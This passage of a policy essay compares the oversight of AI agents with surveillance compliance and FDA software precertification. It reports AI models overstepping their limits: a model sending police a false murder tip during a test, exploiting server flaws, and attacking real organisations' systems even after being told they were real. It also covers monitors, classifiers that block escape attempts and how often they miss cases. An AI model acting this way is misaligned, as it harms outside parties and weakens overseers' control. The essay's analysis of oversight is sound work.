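The FDA also tried a broader approach, in which it would assess a company before its products. In 2017 it chose nine companies for a software precertification pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Samsung. It planned to judge each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a culture of dealing with problems early. A company that did well would be allowed to release lower-risk software without a review and riskier software after a shorter one. The FDA would then check how the products performed in use.

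The FDA programme's appeal was similar to that of Section 702. Software changed too quickly for the usual reviews, and a company with good habits should make good products more often. Critics doubted both the method and its legal basis. In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked the FDA what authority it had to create the programme and how it would protect patients.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. It had tried to test precertification through its ordinary route for new kinds of lower-risk device, but it could not restrict a device category created that way to companies in the pilot. Few suitable products were available, which limited what the agency could learn. It still thought fast-changing software might benefit from a new method of regulation, but said Congress would have to change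 the law.

The pilot therefore did not establish whether a good assessment of a company predicts safe products. The FDA went ahead with change control plans, which are easier to assess than a company's culture. A reviewer can check whether a test suits a particular change, but a judgement about culture has to hold for products the company has not yet designed.

Current AI rules combine parts of both methods. The frameworks in California, New York and the EU's code describe a company's general approach to managing risk, as precertification did, but they can also contain specific commitments, such as the result that would lead a developer to stop a release. Those commitments are the easiest part for an outsider to check. But in California and New York, the developer decides how many to make, and the law gives it little reason to make them precise.

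## How AI agents differ from analysts and search software

Developers also write narrower rules for particular tests. One such set of rules led to an AI case that closely resembles the surveillance violations. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

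Anthropic's instructions for the test banned purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, and told the model not to sign in to websites or open accounts on them. They did not ban sending forms in general. On 18 July the model reached a page with a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

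The tip did little damage, because the website marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had found it during an internal review on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). That was 72 days after the tip was sent. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days later, on 7 October by the police's account and 8 October by its own. The police called the delay "unacceptable". As with the NSA's phone alert list, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem. The tip would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under the California or New York laws.

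Anthropic shut down the test, added a validation step for future ones and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It acted much more quickly and broadly than the FBI did with its participants filter, which stayed on for six months while lawyers studied it. But a company gives up much less by pausing its tests than an intelligence agency does by turning off a tool its staff rely on.

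The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Nothing published contradicts that, but Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can check very little of it.

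It is debatable whether the model broke a rule. It stayed within the wording of its instructions but did something the people who wrote them would not have allowed, much like the NSA lawyers who decided that incoming phone records were not yet "archived". Leaving the name field empty was even consistent with the ban on entering personal data. Instructions for human staff can leave a lot out, because hardly any employee needs to be told not to invent evidence about a murder. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, but the police still received a false statement.

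### Volume, software and self-reporting

The first reason to apply the surveillance record to AI agents is the volume of their work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts in September 2026. These are records of what its models did in tests, training and other work. Reading each one for a minute would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work. The FBI's lawyers, by comparison, had about 25 searches a day to approve. Outsiders can realistically approve only the rules for most of what agents do.

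Those rules also depend on software that may not do what people think it does. Anthropic's search followed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. The NSA's upstream collection went wrong in a similar way, because the official description of the equipment was false and nobody had checked it against the equipment itself.

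This time the false description misled the system that was acting as well as the people overseeing it. That only partly excuses the models, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The company also found that the models never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop the task.

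Outsiders depend on developers' reports much as the FISC depends on the government's. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records but no reason to connect it with an AI company. Developers do not always volunteer such news. In a test in May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to an article in The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarised. Google says the model stopped each time. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that works on AI oversight, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed its October cases voluntarily, but thought the cases showed the need for independent verification. Transluce does such verification itself, but the MI5 and Carter Page cases support the same conclusion.

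### New means, repeated faults and new versions

The comparison is weaker for how an agent acts. A full list of the functions in the FBI's system would have exposed the participants filter, which ran the same kind of search for about ten years. An agent that can write code and use a browser has no such list. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw in another program on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. Nobody writing rules for scientific analysis would have thought to mention that program.

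Anthropic calls most of its October cases "persistence", because Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Human staff do this too, as when some FBI employees found ways to read messages without writing the required reason. But an agent can try many more approaches in an hour than an employee can, and it may have the technical skill to make an unlikely one work. A rule about outcomes therefore works better than a list of forbidden methods. For example, a rule against using another organisation's server without its permission covers the university case however the model got in, although the breach still has to be detected.

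Faults also spread differently among AI agents than among analysts. One FBI analyst who misunderstood the rules caused most of the bureau's search violations over six months, and the remedy was to correct that one person. All copies of a model share the same training, so if one misunderstands a rule, the others probably do too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company's website in four separate runs.

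Copies do not always behave identically, however. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have had a 79 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong, while ten runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of exposing the problem. An approving body should therefore ask how many times a developer ran a test as well as whether the model passed.

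Shared training makes problems easier to fix. NSD's trainers used to reach each FBI field office about once every three years, whereas a developer can replace a model everywhere at once. But the replacement may behave differently in other ways, which undermines one of the FISC's main methods, treating last year's compliance as evidence about next year's. That method makes sense when an agency keeps largely the same staff and systems, but an AI developer may change its model several times in a year under the same written procedures.

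Anthropic's tests show that behaviour can change greatly between versions, and that the size of the measured change depends on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety results, gives a total failure rate of 0.8 per cent for the final version of Claude Mythos Preview on one evaluation, compared with 25.0 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test of destructive behaviour, in which testers wrote the start of the model's response, the new model's rate was 18 to 25 per cent and Opus 4.6's was 40 to 48 per cent. The new model did better both times, but a regulator who saw only the first result would expect far fewer problems than one who saw only the second.

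A procedure's approval therefore needs new measurements whenever the model changes, as the FDA's change control plans already require for medical devices.

### Complete logs and automated review

A developer can keep a much fuller record of an AI agent's work than anyone could keep of an FBI employee's, which is a large advantage in an audit. The record can include every command the agent gives, every page it opens and the text it writes along the way.

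Software can also do much of the review. In Anthropic's large search, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. By comparison, NSD's lawyers checked 9,089 labelled FBI searches for Americans in the year after RISAA. A lawyer who can question the person responsible may well judge a case better than a model reading a transcript, but no team of lawyers could have attempted a search as large as Anthropic's.

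An investigator can even replay an AI agent's decision with different facts. Anthropic did this by changing the facts in a transcript and letting Claude continue from there. The inspectors in the Carter Page case had to rely on documents and witnesses' memories, and they could not test whether an FBI agent would have written a different application in 2016 if one fact had changed.

Automated review still cannot find incidents in records that nobody knows to include. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The NSA had a similar problem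 in 2017, when it could not name every system that held its upstream data.

The reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the model under review. If Claude tends to see a kind of action as harmless, another copy of Claude may overlook it in a transcript. Using a different company's model for part of the review, or having people read a random sample, would reduce that risk. The larger search was for incidents like the four break-ins, so its clean result is consistent with Anthropic's discovery of the much milder police tip 19 days after publishing that result.

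### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Many agents already ask the user to approve individual actions, such as editing a file or running a command. In a March 2026 post about its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic was worried that people stop paying attention after clicking "yes" many times, though the figure does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

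Users also hand over more decisions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps in advance to watching the work and stepping in, much as the Dutch did with some of their oversight of hacking operations.

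Approval requirements also affect people and agents differently. Having to write a reason and find a lawyer discouraged FBI staff from running weak searches, even when nobody refused a request. An agent can write a thousand requests with almost no effort, so the whole burden falls on the person who has to read them. To get the same benefit from agents, an overseer has to limit what comes up for approval.

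An action is a good candidate for individual approval if it is hard to undo or affects someone outside the organisation, and is rare enough for a person to think about each case. Examples include sending information to the police, making a payment, deleting the only copy of some data, publishing software and using a password or token that the agent found for itself. In the same February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If only those needed approval, a system that takes 10,000 actions a day would produce about 80 requests. A small team could handle 80, although that is three times what the FBI's lawyers deal with. A later audit can usually cover actions such as reading a file or running a calculation.

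As with the FBI's filter, it is difficult to recognise which actions need approval. Anthropic's instructions for the July test already singled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, and an approval rule with the same list would have let the murder tip through. A better design might follow Judge Walton's 2009 order on phone records, which was a general ban with listed exceptions. Software could similarly hold back anything an agent tries to send to an outside website unless the site is on an approved list. This would stop some harmless actions, since using a search box also sends a form, but mistakes in the list would mostly cause delays.

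The person approving an action needs to see the action itself. A user who reads only an agent's summary of its plan is relying on someone else's account, as the judges in the Carter Page case did when they ruled on the FBI's account of the evidence. For the police tip, the full text of the form would have been enough, because any reader could have asked how a computer program could have witnessed something on a street in Philadelphia.

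Developers are also giving the job to software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Surveillance agencies had nothing comparable for most of their history, because their auditors usually reviewed searches weeks or months later. Anthropic has since built more tools, which blocked all the October cases in tests, according to Bot Mutiny.

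That result is encouraging but limited, because the company knew those cases when it built the tools. Walton made the same objection to the NSA's software fixes in 2009. Anthropic's March figures give a better idea of how automated approval performs. The classifier for Claude Code wrongly stopped only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted. The classifier is probably safer than a user who approves everything, but less safe than a careful person with time to read. It would be sensible for software to check every action and send the few serious ones to a person.

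### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider can't learn from either kind of approval whether the company's controls work. On 15 October 2026, six days after disclosing the police tip, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. METR was already investigating the cybersecurity incidents under a separate agreement. That investigation was to last eight weeks, with a possible extension, and Anthropic let its employees share confidential information with the investigators.

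OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope.

The FISC has nobody in that position. NSD's lawyers come closest. They watched people work and so discovered the participants filter, the kind of discovery that someone based in the building is well placed to make. Outside scrutiny can also help before it formally begins. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had to assemble transcripts for METR, and the NSA's alert list became known because someone had to explain it at a briefing.

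No court backs these evaluators, so much of their influence depends on what they can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Some of these limits are reasonable, since a report that explained an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. But the redactions in the FISC's opinions mostly cover the technical causes of violations, which are also what an AI company is most likely to consider confidential. If a company's redactions expanded to cover these causes, readers would learn that something had gone wrong but little about why.

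The bank comparison also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, and a bank cannot refuse to be examined. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators in and set the terms. Because METR works inside both companies, it can notice when one has a safeguard that the other lacks, but anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

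### Secrecy and AI in national security

The public knows about the police tip because a private company published it. If an intelligence agency's own AI agent did something similar, the records would probably be classified. Secrecy already hides most national security decisions from the public and much of Congress, and AI adds systems whose reasoning even their users may be unable to explain. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, argues that this combination makes it harder to establish whether an agency is acting lawfully and competently, and harder to hold it responsible.

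The surveillance record supports her concern but also suggests that the second problem predates modern AI. In 2009 nobody at the NSA fully understood its phone records system, which was ordinary software, until specialists diagrammed it piece by piece. Nobody can break down a large AI model that completely. But an agency with complete transcripts could rerun an AI agent's decision with the facts changed, which the NSA's engineers could not do with an analyst's decision.

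In an earlier Lawfare article, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Deeks suggested that Congress borrow from covert action law, under which the president must approve each operation and the intelligence committees must be told. For the riskiest uses of AI, this would make a named official responsible and give some members of Congress a chance to object. But the president would be approving a use, such as an agent that defends military networks, and that one approval could lead to thousands of separate actions. To learn what the agent had done, the committees would need the agency's logs and someone with the clearance and technical skill to read them.
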